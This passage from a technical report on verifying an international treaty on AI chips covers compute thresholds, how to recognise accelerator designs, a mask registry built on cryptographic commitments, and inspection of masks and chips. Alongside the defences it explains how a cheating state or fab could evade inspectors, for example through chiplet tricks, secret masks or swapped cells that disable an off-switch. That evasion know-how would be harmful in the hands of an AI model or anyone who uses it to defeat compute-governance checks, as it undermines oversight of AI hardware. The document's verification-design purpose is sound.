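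The EU's difficulty in listing these chips is a warning for treaty drafters. The EU normally takes its list from international export-control groups that decide by consensus, so any member can block a change. In 2024 the European Commission referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies in one of these groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement. EU member states bypassed the group by making commitments among themselves in May 2025 and again in April 2026, and the Commission then added the extra items. A treaty registry would face the same problem whenever a new kind of AI chip fell outside its definitions. The parties could not bypass a veto in the same way, because inspectors in a rival's fab would have no right to demand entries for chips it had never agreed to declare. The treaty would therefore need a way to update the definitions without unanimous consent.

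## Deciding which designs count as AI chips

A treaty on AI chips needs a definition that an examiner can apply to a design before the fab prints it. US and EU law define these chips mainly by computing power, which is close to what treaty members would want to limit, but an examiner can't read it directly from a layout file. Other features, such as chip size and the number of multipliers, are visible in the file and can largely substitute for it.

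### Measuring computing power

AI models spend most of their computing on one operation, the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The US and the EU both use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which counts how many of these operations a chip can do at its peak and gives more weight to longer numbers:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

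The factor of 2 follows the datasheet convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value among them. For scale, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US licence requirement for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to certain foreign companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 processors, or 16,000 TPP each.

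Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts towards the area. These transistors rise above the wafer's surface, and fabs have used them since roughly the 16-nanometre generation. A density limit catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

BIS published the US thresholds below in January 2025. The EU threshold of 6,000 dates from the 2025 update, and the lower band took effect on 20 November 2026, according to National Law Review.

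| List | TPP | Performance density | Chips covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, upper class | 4,800 or more | Any | All |
| US, upper class | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Data-centre chips |
| US, lower class | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Data-centre chips |
| US, lower class | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Data-centre chips |
| EU | 6,000 or more | Any | All |
| EU | 1,600 to under 6,000 | 5.92 or more | Data-centre chips |

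Suppose an examiner finds 500,000 eight-bit multiply-accumulate units in a layout, each completing one operation per clock cycle. At 1.5 GHz they perform 750 trillion operations a second, so the chip's TPP is 2 × 750 × 8 = 12,000, well above every threshold in the table. At 0.5 GHz its TPP is only 4,000.

The slower chip's class then depends on its area. If it covers 600 mm², its density is 6.7, and a data-centre version falls in the upper US class and on the EU list. If it covers 800 mm², its density is 5.0, and a data-centre version falls in the lower US class and is not on the EU list. A version that isn't meant for data centres is on neither list at either size. The layout shows the multipliers and the area, but not the clock speed or the intended customer.

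An examiner could estimate a chip's highest possible clock speed with timing-analysis software, which design teams already use to find the slowest path through a circuit. The result would depend on voltage, cooling and the fab's transistor data, but the examiner should still be able to catch a designer who claims 0.5 GHz for circuits that can run at 1.5 GHz. Under the US rules, TPP is the theoretical maximum, but BIS takes this to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's documents. A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty could understate the figure in those documents.

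A simpler solution is to assume the same high clock speed for every chip. At 2 GHz, a TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 150,000 eight-bit multipliers, and the H100's 16,000 to 500,000. An examiner can count multipliers, so the treaty could set its limit as a number of them, adjusted for bit length. This would catch some slow chips that pose little risk, but it would stop developers from claiming a low clock speed, which is the easiest way to argue that a design falls below the limit.

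### What the size of a chip reveals

A chip's size is the easiest evidence to check, since the fab doesn't have to rely on what its customer says. The US method estimates the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the maximum number of transistors that the process can fit in a square millimetre. The estimate is usually higher than the true count and never lower, so a chip with an estimate below the limit is certain to be below it. In close cases, the fab can count the transistors in the layout file with standard design software.

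The US limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. For packages without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. On a process that fits 150 million transistors in a square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up 200 mm², less than a quarter of the exposure field.

BIS previously told fabs to look out for chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but then found that chips with fewer could exceed the performance threshold. It now considers it very unlikely that a package below the new limits is an advanced AI chip. This seems too optimistic judging by the H100, which has 80 billion transistors according to Nvidia. A chip with 30 billion transistors and the same ratio of TPP to transistors would have a TPP of about 6,000. The limit would have to be about 24 billion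 to exclude chips with a TPP of 4,800, and about 8 billion to exclude those with a TPP of 1,600. Recent high-end phone processors have more than 8 billion transistors, so they would be above the lower of these limits.

Size is also a poor guide for large chips, because server processors and network switches can have tens of billions of transistors but very few multipliers. An inspectorate could use size to clear small, simple chips quickly, but it would have to examine the internal design of the rest.

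### What the layout shows

An AI accelerator has a distinctive floor plan. The table shows how it usually differs from the chips a cheating state would most likely claim to be making instead.

| Type of chip | Multiplier arrays | Memory | Other large blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator | Repeated across much of the chip | Usually HBM, plus large on-chip memories | Fast links to other accelerators |
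| Phone processor | One fairly small AI block | Low-power memory outside the chip | Camera, display and often radio circuits |
| Graphics chip | Inside many identical cores | Usually ordinary graphics memory | Drawing circuits and display outputs |
| Network switch | Few | On-chip buffers for data in transit | Fast links around the edge |

The website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, has a draft treaty with notes. According to the notes, AI chips and phone chips are "easily differentiated" because AI chips have large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, although designs will change. This is probably right for phone processors. An AI block that performs 40 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which is typical of a recent high-end phone, has a TPP of only 320. It needs about 10,000 multipliers at 2 GHz, a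 fiftieth of the H100's equivalent. An examiner who can see the layout can therefore easily clear a genuine phone chip.

Multiplier arrays are the best single piece of evidence, because a chip cannot have a high TPP without them. Layout files also make them fairly easy to count. A GDSII file can store a repeated block once and list the positions of its copies, so an examiner who identifies one multiplier can look up how many there are. A designer could "flatten" the file to remove this structure, but software can still search the polygons for repeated shapes. Laying out every copy differently would defeat the search, but it would take much more design work and probably make the chip slower.

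On-chip memory is also easy to see because it consists of dense, regular grids. Its share of the chip is weaker evidence, since server processors and network switches also need large memories. But a chip with hundreds of thousands of multipliers and large memories close to them is very likely an AI accelerator, even if it is labeled as something else.

The processor's masks show its connections to the HBM stacks, though not the stacks themselves. Each stack needs more than a thousand data lines, which form dense strips along the edges of the chip. An examiner who finds several such strips on a supposed phone processor should ask why they are there. The absence of strips is much weaker evidence that a chip isn't meant for AI. Groq, for example, has built AI chips that use only on-chip memory, and a designer could also use slower external memory and accept a less efficient chip.

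Fast links to other chips matter because large AI models run on many processors at once. Network switches also have many fast links, so the examiner has to check the circuits between them. These circuits mostly do arithmetic in an AI accelerator and mostly sort and store data in a switch.

### Recognising circuits from a netlist

If the pattern in the layout is unclear, an examiner can extract the netlist, which lists the gates and their connections, and work out what the circuits do. Extracting a netlist is routine, since design teams already do it to check their own layouts. Recognising a multiplier among the gates is harder because, as *AppGNN* (2022) explains, synthesis usually discards the information about what each block does and where it ends.

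Researchers have tried to recover the missing information with graph neural networks, which are machine-learning models for data made up of connected points. One of these, GNN-RE, treats each gate as a point and uses the gate's type and neighbours to predict which kind of block it belongs to. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022) reports that GNN-RE labelled more than 80 percent of gates correctly. The test circuits combined several blocks, such as multipliers, adders and finite state machines, which are small control circuits. An AI chip contains the same kinds of block, but it has hundreds of thousands of multipliers, along with memories, links and other circuits that could cause the model to mislabel gates.

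An accuracy of 80 percent would be enough to point an examiner towards likely multipliers, but not to count them. Averaging over thousands of copies would not remove the errors, because the model would tend to make the same mistake on each copy. The examiner can test a suspected multiplier by simulating it with pairs of numbers and checking whether it outputs their products. Ordinary search software could then find the other copies.

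Another approach sorts a chip's registers, the small circuits that hold values between clock cycles. Some hold data, while others hold the state of the control logic and determine what the chip does next. *ReIGNN* (Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo, 2021) combines a graph neural network with an analysis of loops in the circuit to tell the two apart. On a set of benchmark designs, it reached 96.5 percent balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each type of register.

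This would help an examiner separate a chip's arithmetic from its control logic, and perhaps find a hidden operating mode, but it would not reveal how fast the chip is. AI accelerators might also be harder to analyze than the benchmarks, because a multiply-accumulate unit feeds its running total back into itself. This puts a data register in a loop, and control registers are typically in loops too.

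The size of AI chips is a further obstacle. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) also identifies control registers, and its tests and theoretical analysis suggest that it can handle netlists with millions of gates. But a chip with 30 billion transistors, two-thirds of them in memory, would have 2.5 billion gates outside memory if the average gate had four transistors, which is hundreds of times as many. The repetition in AI chips would help, since an examiner could analyse one core and then confirm that the others match it.

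Designers could also build arithmetic circuits that the software was not trained on. Approximate circuits, for example, give slightly wrong answers in exchange for a smaller area or lower power use. *AppGNN* shows that the graph of an approximate 12-bit adder looks different from that of an exact one. AI models often tolerate small errors, so an accelerator could plausibly use such circuits for legitimate reasons. An examiner simulating a circuit would have to count nearly correct products as evidence of a multiplier.

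All of these methods start from a netlist, so the process node affects them mainly through the set of gates it offers. Scale is a bigger concern, because none of the reported results shows that the methods work on full-size accelerators. A treaty could make the task much easier by requiring designers to submit their source code and a map of the chip's blocks. The software would then only have to flag places where the map looked wrong for a human to investigate.

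### Borderline designs

Graphics chips are probably the hardest to classify when nobody is trying to cheat. Modern ones contain matrix multipliers for improving images, and the same circuits can train AI models. Nvidia used one chip design, the AD102, in both its RTX 4090 gaming card and its L40 data-centre card. The US and EU lists treat less powerful chips differently depending on whether they are meant for data centres, but this would not work for masks, because the same set can make chips for both products. Display circuits don't stop a buyer from putting gaming cards in a data centre, so a treaty should classify graphics chips by their multipliers and, if states want to protect gaming, allow a separate quota for them.

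Chiplets are small dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that a packaging company joins into one larger processor, which can exceed a threshold even if each die is below it. For example, a die with a TPP of 1,500 is below every US and EU threshold, but four of them in one package have a TPP of 6,000, which is enough for the upper US class and the EU list. BIS warns of a similar trick, in which a customer orders a die with slightly fewer transistors than the limit and hires another company to build it into a more powerful package. An examiner can look for the wide, short-range links that join dies together, and should classify a die that has them by the largest package it could be part of.

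Designers could also use chiplets to lower performance density. In the earlier example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 600 mm² had a density of 6.7. Adding a nearly idle 100 mm² die from an advanced process would lower this to 5.7, moving a data-centre chip into the lower US class and off the EU list without changing its computing power. A treaty could prevent this by counting only the area around the multipliers, or by dropping density and setting a lower TPP limit for all chips.

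Programmable logic chips have no fixed function when they leave the fab. They contain general-purpose blocks, and often many multipliers, which the customer configures into a particular circuit. Chips made from the same masks can therefore become radio receivers or AI accelerators. The US list of AI chips includes programmable logic among its examples, and Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual use list* shows a separate EU entry for user-configurable devices in the 2025 update. The safest approach for a registry is to count the built-in multipliers plus the most that the customer could build from the general-purpose blocks. Multipliers built this way take up much more space and run more slowly, so only the largest chips should come near the limit.

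Manufacturers also switch off parts of finished chips, because the parts are faulty or to make a cheaper product. They can do this with tiny fuses or with software, and neither method changes the masks. After the US tightened its export rules in 2023, Nvidia released a version of the RTX 4090 for China with about 11 percent of its cores disabled. A mask registry should record the full number of cores, because the fab could leave them all on in the next batch. Software limits are especially weak evidence of a chip's capability, since someone may later remove them.

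Tests of finished chips can provide some of the information missing from the layout. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent laboratory in the US must check every shipment, usually by testing a sample it chooses, and confirm the chips' declared TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. Under a treaty, such a test would give a lower bound on a chip's performance, because its owner might unlock more later, and the multiplier count and timing analysis would give a rough upper bound.

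Private companies also classify finished chips. TechInsights' *Compliance and Supply Chain Monitor* advertises a service that matches chip teardown results to export categories, including the US category for AI chips. The sales page gives no error rates, but it suggests that an inspectorate could hire commercial examiners.

Some designers will aim just below the treaty's limit. About three and a half chips with a TPP of 4,700 have the same peak computing power as one H100, although linking more chips wastes some of it. If the treaty limits each state's total computing power and counts smaller chips towards it, a state gains nothing by splitting one large chip into several small ones. The US data-centre rule already uses a total, and 12 million TPP would cover about 2,550 of these smaller chips. A ban on powerful designs can't count smaller chips in this way, so its limit would need to be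 well below the level that worries the parties, so that a design just under the limit is still tolerable.

### Registering AI chips or every design

An inspectorate could require entries only for AI chips, or for every design that a declared fab makes on its advanced processes. Registering only AI chips seems cheaper and would spare phone and car companies from revealing anything. But it would remove most of the value of a mask registry, because most masks in the fab could legally be unregistered. An inspector who found an unregistered mask would have to prove that it was for an AI chip, which is rarely possible from one layer of wiring.

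If every design must be registered, an inspector only has to check whether the mask is on the list. Registering every design also suits a ban better. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* suggest banning all new AI chips if states can't monitor production and prevent smuggling, and then checking that the remaining fabs make only other kinds of chip. A registry of only AI chips would be empty under such a ban, so inspectors would need a list of permitted designs.

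The number of entries looks manageable. The 2019 industry survey counted 2,789 EUV masks in a year. If each set contained four to fourteen EUV masks, that was about 200 to 700 sets, including any replacements. EUV production has since grown, and fabs without EUV would add more sets, but even several thousand sets a year would be far fewer than the number of chips they print. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that only two or three plants support the TSMC 5-nanometre processes used to make most AI chips, so inspectors could start with a few sites.

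Secrecy is a more serious objection. A phone company may reasonably object to showing foreign inspectors its next processor under a treaty on AI. BIS notes that contracts may even forbid the fab to analyse a customer's design file. Registering every design therefore makes sense only if most entries reveal very little. An ordinary entry could list the chip's area, transistor count and masks, along with a commitment to the layout file. The designer would have to disclose more only if the chip had many multipliers, HBM connections or links for joining dies.

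Inspectors could not rely on random checks to find AI chips registered as ordinary designs. If a fab registered 1,000 designs as ordinary in a year and one was really an AI chip, opening 50 of the files at random would give only a 5 percent chance of finding it. Screening software would have to run on every file, perhaps on a computer inside the fab that reported only the number of multipliers and whether certain connections were present. It would be difficult to get states to agree on the software and trust the computer, but the software's task would be much simpler than the one in the netlist research. It would only have to flag a supposed phone chip that had 500,000 multipliers where 10,000 would be normal.

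The limit for closer examination should be low, because missing an AI chip is much worse than wrongly flagging a phone processor. A single mask set could print hundreds of thousands of the missed chips before anyone looked again, while a wrong flag from the software lets a few inspectors see a design that its owner would rather keep private. A limit of 50,000 eight-bit multipliers, which corresponds to a TPP of 1,600 at 2 GHz, would still be five times what the example phone processor needs. Many graphics chips would exceed this limit, and their designers would have to accept a closer examination.

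## Filing a design and proving that a mask matches it

When inspectors pick up a mask in a declared fab, they need to find its registry entry and confirm that its pattern belongs to the design in that entry. The designer wants to keep the design away from experts who work for a rival state. Commitments can largely satisfy both sides. But a commitment only fixes the contents of a file, and a dishonest fab could make its mask from a different file, so inspectors also need physical checks.

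### What an entry would contain

The designer, the fab and the mask shop would fill in the entry in stages, because none of them has all the information at tape-out.

| Field | Contents | Who files it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Designer and its ultimate owner, customer, fab, process | Designer, before tape-out |
| Type of chip | Area, transistor count, number of multipliers, links to memory or other dies | Designer, at tape-out |
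| Design commitments | One commitment for each drawn layer of the layout file | Designer, at tape-out |
| Mask list | Number of masks in the set, the layer each one prints, chips per exposure field | Fab, before the first mask |
| Preparation record | Commitments to the software versions, settings and edits | Mask team, after data preparation |
| Mask commitments | One commitment for each mask's final data | Mask team, before the shop writes that mask |
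| Physical record | The mask's label and inspection results | Mask shop, after writing |

The mask list has to be complete before the shop writes any masks, because otherwise the fab could add a mask later and claim it was part of the set. The mask commitments can follow one at a time, so the shop could start on the first few layers while the mask team prepared the rest. If the designer later revises one layer, only the affected masks need new commitments.

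Inspectors need to know the number of chips per exposure field to convert a count of exposures into a count of chips. A mask set that prints two processors in each field makes twice as many per wafer as one that prints a single processor.

The registry also needs protection against backdating. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten suggest that a state sign each of its periodic declarations together with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous one. If fabs did the same with their entries, nobody could delete an old entry or insert a backdated one without breaking the chain of hashes. The inspectorate would also have to record when it received each commitment, to show later that the entry existed before the mask did.

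### Why a hash of the design file is not enough

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. To commit to a layout file, the designer adds a long random number to it, hashes the two together and publishes the result. The designer can later reveal the file and the number so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The random number stops a rival who suspects that a chip contains a certain memory block from hashing that block and looking for a match.

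Changing a single bit of a file changes its whole hash. Mask data preparation changes far more than one bit, so a hash of the designer's file would not match even a mask made faithfully from that file.

The hash can also change when the geometry doesn't. The same polygons produce different hashes in GDSII and OASIS, or when software lists them in a different order. A simple solution is for everyone to convert the file to a standard form before hashing, with each polygon listed once, in a fixed order. This doesn't help with optical corrections, which change the shapes themselves, or with the physical mask, because no two measurements of it give exactly the same data.

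Inspectors therefore need one commitment to the design, another to the mask data, and a test of whether the two match. They could repeat the mask team's work, running the same software with the same settings on the registered layout and requiring an identical result. The result would be easy to judge, but inspectors would need the fab's confidential models of its process. By Nvidia's estimate, repeating the work for a full mask set would also take tens of millions of processor hours, so inspectors could do it only for small areas.

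Inspectors could instead simulate what the corrected pattern will produce and compare the result with the original design. *Simulation-based verification for MPC corrected mask designs* (Unal, Duff and colleagues, 2022) describes software that does this for mask process correction, which compensates for distortions that arise when the mask shop writes and etches the plate. The software predicts the outlines on the finished mask, compares them with the target design and flags any difference larger than a tolerance set by the user. Inspectors would also need to simulate the image on the wafer to cover optical proximity correction.

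The simulation uses a different algorithm from the correction, so it can catch the correction software's mistakes. However, both use the same model of the process. A fab could mislead the inspectors by supplying a false model, so they would need to test the model against measurements of real masks. A cheater could also make changes small enough to fall within the tolerance. A few nanometres might be enough to thin a wire so that a security feature fails early, though not enough to add a circuit.

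### Committing to a mask in tiles

If a mask has a single commitment, the fab can only prove what is in it by revealing the whole pattern. Philippe and colleagues solved a similar problem for a possible North Korean declaration of nuclear sites. They lay a grid of 151,200 points over a map of the country and commit to each point separately, including the empty ones. They then build a Merkle tree by hashing the commitments in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash is left. The state publishes this final hash at the start of negotiations. It can later reveal any one site, along with the few hashes that connect it to the published hash, without revealing the others.

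The grid could just as well cover a mask. The largest pattern on a standard plate measures 104 by 132 mm, which makes 13,728 tiles of one square millimetre. The fab would need only 14 hashes to prove that a tile belonged to the registered mask. A check could then go as follows:

1. The designer and the mask team file the final hash for each drawn layer and each mask.
2. A public source of random numbers, which neither side controls, selects the tiles.
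3. The fab opens those tiles, and the inspectors check them against the filed hashes.
4. The inspectors repeat or simulate the corrections and compare the tiles with the same area of the design.
5. They compare the tiles with the pattern on the plate.

In the fourth step the fab also has to open a narrow margin around each tile, because optical corrections depend on neighbouring shapes. The tiles have to be chosen after the filing, or the fab could prepare honest data for only those tiles. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) proposes using public random numbers to choose which missile silos a state should show to be empty. Outsiders can repeat the selection and confirm that nobody steered it.

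The number of tiles to open depends on how much of the mask a cheater has changed. If 1 percent of the tiles differ, the formula for sampling chips shows that opening 300 at random will find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use the same reasoning in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to check files on an untrusted server. In their example of a file with 10,000 blocks, 460 random checks detect a 1 percent corruption more than 99 percent of the time. The total number of blocks or tiles hardly matters, so larger masks don't need larger samples to detect the same percentage of changes.

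Opening a sample of tiles will probably miss a small change. If a cheater alters 14 of the 13,728 tiles, opening 300 finds at least one altered tile only about 27 percent of the time. If the cheater alters only one tile, the chance is 2 percent.

Opening a random sample of tiles is good enough for a treaty that limits or bans AI chips. A mask for an AI processor differs from a mask for a phone chip almost everywhere, so even a handful of tiles would expose the substitution. Random sampling isn't good enough for a required off-switch, which a cheater might disable by altering a few transistors. Placing many copies of the security block around the chip helps. If the copies occupied 500 tiles and the cheater had to alter all of them, 300 random tiles would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if all the copies send their signals through one wire, the cheater can disable them all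 by cutting that wire, which changes only one tile. Inspectors should always open the tiles that contain security features and their connections, and choose only the rest at random.

Ateniese and colleagues add redundant data to a file so that its owner can repair small corruptions. This wouldn't work for a mask, because the fab will print an altered transistor whatever the rest of the plate contains. Their method would, however, solve another problem for the registry, which is that a commitment is useless if the designer has lost the file, or claims to have lost it, by the time inspectors want to open it. Without seeing the file's contents, inspectors could regularly challenge whoever stores it to prove that it is still intact.

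### Logging the changes between file and mask

Inspectors' job would be easier if they also had a reliable record of what the mask team did to the file. The *Fab Forensics* protocol from Bloom and colleagues would create such a record for a fab's customers. Each computer that handles the design contains a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip with a secret signing key. The TPM also keeps a running hash, combining each new item in the record with the previous hash, so changing an early item would alter every later hash.

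The designer encrypts the layout file and sends it to an editing workstation, where the TPM hashes the logging software and then the file. If an employee has replaced the software, its hash will be wrong. The fab's workers then adjust polygons to suit the process, and the software logs each edit with the worker's login, the workstation and the time. When they save their work, the TPM signs the new hash and the workstation returns it to the designer with the edits. The designer repeats the calculation on its own copy of the file and can see exactly what the fab changed.

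The next computer checks the signature and converts the edited file into mask data. It adds a digest of the masks' geometry, signs the updated hash and sends it to the designer and the mask printer. Finally, the printer's TPM adds a serial number that identifies one production run, taken from a pool issued to the fab, and signs the record again. If someone swaps the file between two of these stages, the next hash will not match the one the designer already has.

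The masks also print part of the record on every chip. This can be a pattern in an unused area, which a laboratory reads by imaging the chip, or a small read-only memory that anyone can read through one of the chip's pins. Bloom and colleagues estimate that three log entries would take 936 transistors per mask, not counting the circuits that read them. A set of 80 masks would need about 75,000 transistors, or a millionth of the number in an H100. More edits would take more space. Printing only the final hash would save space and still reveal tampering, but not who did it or at which stage.

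All of this depends on an honest fab owner. Bloom and colleagues argue that owners have legal and financial obligations to their customers, whereas a competitor might bribe an individual employee. They also assume that the employee can install software but cannot tamper with the hardware. Neither assumption is safe under a treaty, because the owner may be cheating with the state's help. The owner could open the TPMs, or prepare secret masks on computers that log nothing. In the protocol, the fab also provides the hash of the approved editing software, so a dishonest owner could approve a version that leaves some edits out of the log.

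The mark on the chip has a similar weakness, because anyone who can make a mask can copy the mark from a registered design onto a secret one. Inspectors should use the mark to find the registry entry it refers to, and then compare the chip with that entry. The serial number is part of the mask, so extra wafers made from the same masks carry the same valid number as the wafers the customer ordered. This makes the number less useful against overbuilding than Bloom and colleagues suggest, since they expect extra production to show up as reused or out-of-range numbers.

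An inspectorate could keep the chain of signed hashes but take over the owner's role. It would supply the security hardware, approve the software, issue the keys and serial numbers, and receive a copy of every signature. Ordinary TPMs are not built to resist physical attack, so the inspectorate would need the more expensive tamper-resistant processors that Bloom and colleagues mention as an alternative. Bloom and colleagues leave open what kind of digest would best summarise a mask's geometry, but a tree of tiles would be a good candidate.

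Even a perfect log covers only the masks that pass through the logged computers. Nobody appears to have tested the protocol in a working fab, and Bloom and colleagues list the time and money it would require among the open questions. The protocol would still make honest fabs easier to check, and it would force a dishonest one to run a separate, secret line for preparing masks.

### Comparing the plate with its data

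Mask shops already have machines that scan a finished mask and compare it with the design data. In die-to-database inspection, software calculates how each part of the mask should look through the machine's optics and flags any place where the real image differs. Another common method, die-to-die inspection, compares copies of a chip on the same mask. It is of little use for a treaty because a false pattern would pass if every copy contained it, and a mask for a processor that fills the whole exposure field has only one copy.

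Die-to-database inspection would reveal both dirt and a wrong pattern, as long as the machine compares the mask with the right data. Bloom and colleagues point out that ordinary mask inspection does not catch changes made while editing the design file. The shop writes the mask from the altered data and then compares it with the same data, so the two agree. Treaty inspectors would have to check the data against the registered commitment and then make sure that the machine used that data.

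Inspectors would also have to trust the machine, which belongs to the mask shop or the fab. A dishonest operator could feed it a stored image of a compliant mask. Inspectors could bring a test plate with errors known only to them and check whether the machine reports them all. They could also examine some randomly chosen tiles with their own microscope. An electron microscope would give the sharpest images, but its beam cannot pass through a pellicle, so inspectors would have to use it before the shop mounts one.

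Checking the mask has two advantages over checking the chip. The pattern is four times as large, and inspectors can examine each layer separately without destroying anything. If two circuits behave differently and the fab processes their wafers identically, at least one of their masks must differ. That difference may be very hard to see in a finished chip, where many layers are stacked.

A correct mask does not prove that the fab used it. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes a foundry that makes a separate mask with a malicious circuit and uses it for only part of a batch. A laboratory that took apart a few chips could easily miss the altered ones. The same trick would fool inspectors who saw only the good mask, so they also need to check some chips and know which masks the scanners loaded.

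### Comparing finished chips with the layout

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) describes the most useful test of this kind, which used four real chips from progressively newer processes. A red team altered the design files so that each chip appeared to contain ten malicious changes, four of them extra logic cells (small standard circuits, such as gates) and six of them wrong cells. The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to look for the differences.

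| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The false alarms were few enough to check by hand, and dust or debris caused 161 of them. But all three misses were on the newest chip, which was made with a 28 nm process, several generations older than those used for leading AI chips.

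Chip size is an even bigger obstacle. The team needed 36 hours to photograph 0.96 mm² of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, photographing a full-field processor of 858 mm² would take one microscope more than three and a half years, and smaller features would take longer because they need sharper images. Inspectors could photograph ten random patches of one square millimetre each in about 16 days, which would be enough to confirm that a chip broadly matched the registered design, but not to find a single altered cell.

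Puschner and colleagues also photographed only the layer containing the cells, so their method would miss a change in the wiring above it. Checking the wiring would mean stripping and photographing the chip layer by layer, which multiplies the work by the number of layers.

The misses at 28 nm could have been due to poor images or to cells that look alike. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reexamined the same images to find out. They described each type of cell by the positions of its vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and combined 50 examples of each type to reduce the effect of noise. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored the similarity from 0 to 1.

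The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre one. Five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre process had a perfect score, meaning their via patterns were identical. The 90- and 40-nanometre processes had one such pair each, and the closest pair in the 65-nanometre process scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs were opposites, such as an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. Better microscopes would reduce noise but would not distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places.

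Dorschel and colleagues showed that such a swap could make a processor treat every program as if it had the highest level of privilege. In the layout of a small open-source processor called Ibex, they exchanged two inverter or buffer cells in a 28-nanometre version and three cells in a 65-nanometre version, without moving any wires. They did not manufacture the altered processors, but they had images of nearly all the cells, so they could tell what an inspector would have seen.

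An off-switch relies on a similar yes-or-no decision, so it could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The swap would also fit in one or two tiles, so random tile checks would probably miss it. A complete comparison of the mask data with the approved design would find it at once, because the software would compare exact shapes instead of blurred images. For required features, inspectors should therefore rely on complete comparisons of data and plates, and use chip imaging mainly to confirm that the fab used those plates.

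Designers can also make the swap harder to hide. Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from their 28-nanometre design. This increased area by 0.013 percent and power use by 0.022 percent, and affected timing by 0.047 percent. A cheater could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. These effects are small enough that a treaty could require the exclusion for security blocks.

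Their software also found all 24 replaced cells from the 2023 test, including the three that the blue team had missed. It produced fewer false alarms at 90 and 28 nm, but more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where it mistook bright spots in the images for vias. Analysing the 28 nm chip took about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of manual work. The main limitation is that they tested only one cell library per process and only swaps within that library. They expect cells to look even more alike on newer processes, and neither study included a chip as advanced as an AI processor.

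Inspectors who only want to identify a chip's design can use a faster method. In *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, the hardware engineer bunnie photographs a chip's circuits without damaging them by shining infrared light through the back of the chip, since silicon is transparent at these wavelengths. His automated microscope takes seconds per square millimetre. At ten seconds per square millimetre, a full-field processor would take under two and a half hours.

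The images are too coarse to show individual transistors or most of the wiring. They show single gates on a 130-nanometre chip, and on a 22-nanometre chip they give an upper limit on the number of gates in an area. They also show how many memories and processor cores a chip has, which should be enough to tell an AI accelerator from a phone processor. The method needs a clear view of the back of the chip, preferably polished, so inspectors might have to remove a cooling lid or examine the chip before packaging. Inspectors could then check hundreds of chips for false labels and send a few to the electron microscope.

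### How much the designer has to reveal

A tile of one square millimetre on the mask covers a square 0.25 mm across on the wafer, which holds more than 9 million transistors at a density of 150 million per square millimetre. If inspectors opened the same 300 tiles on every layer, they would see the complete circuits of 2.8 billion transistors, and few designers would accept this.

Smaller tiles reveal much less. If each tile measured 0.1 mm on the mask, there would be about 1.4 million of them, and checking 300 would expose 28 million transistors. The chance of detecting a change to 1 percent of the tiles would still be 95 percent, but the chance of finding a change in a single tile would fall from 2 percent to 0.02 percent. Small tiles therefore suit limits and bans, where a false mask differs nearly everywhere, but they make it even more important to deliberately select the tiles around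 security features.

Inspectors could also open different tiles on different masks, so that they never saw a complete circuit. They could still compare the masks with their data, but they couldn't check the mask team's corrections. One mask can combine shapes from nine or more drawn layers, and inspectors would need all of those layers for the same area.

If the fab had a sealed computer for screening designs, the computer could also compare every tile and report only whether they matched. This would avoid much of the trade-off and catch the small changes that random checks miss. Both sides would still have to trust the computer, but showing a few random tiles to human inspectors would independently test its results. For an ordinary phone chip, those tiles could be the only part of the design disclosed.

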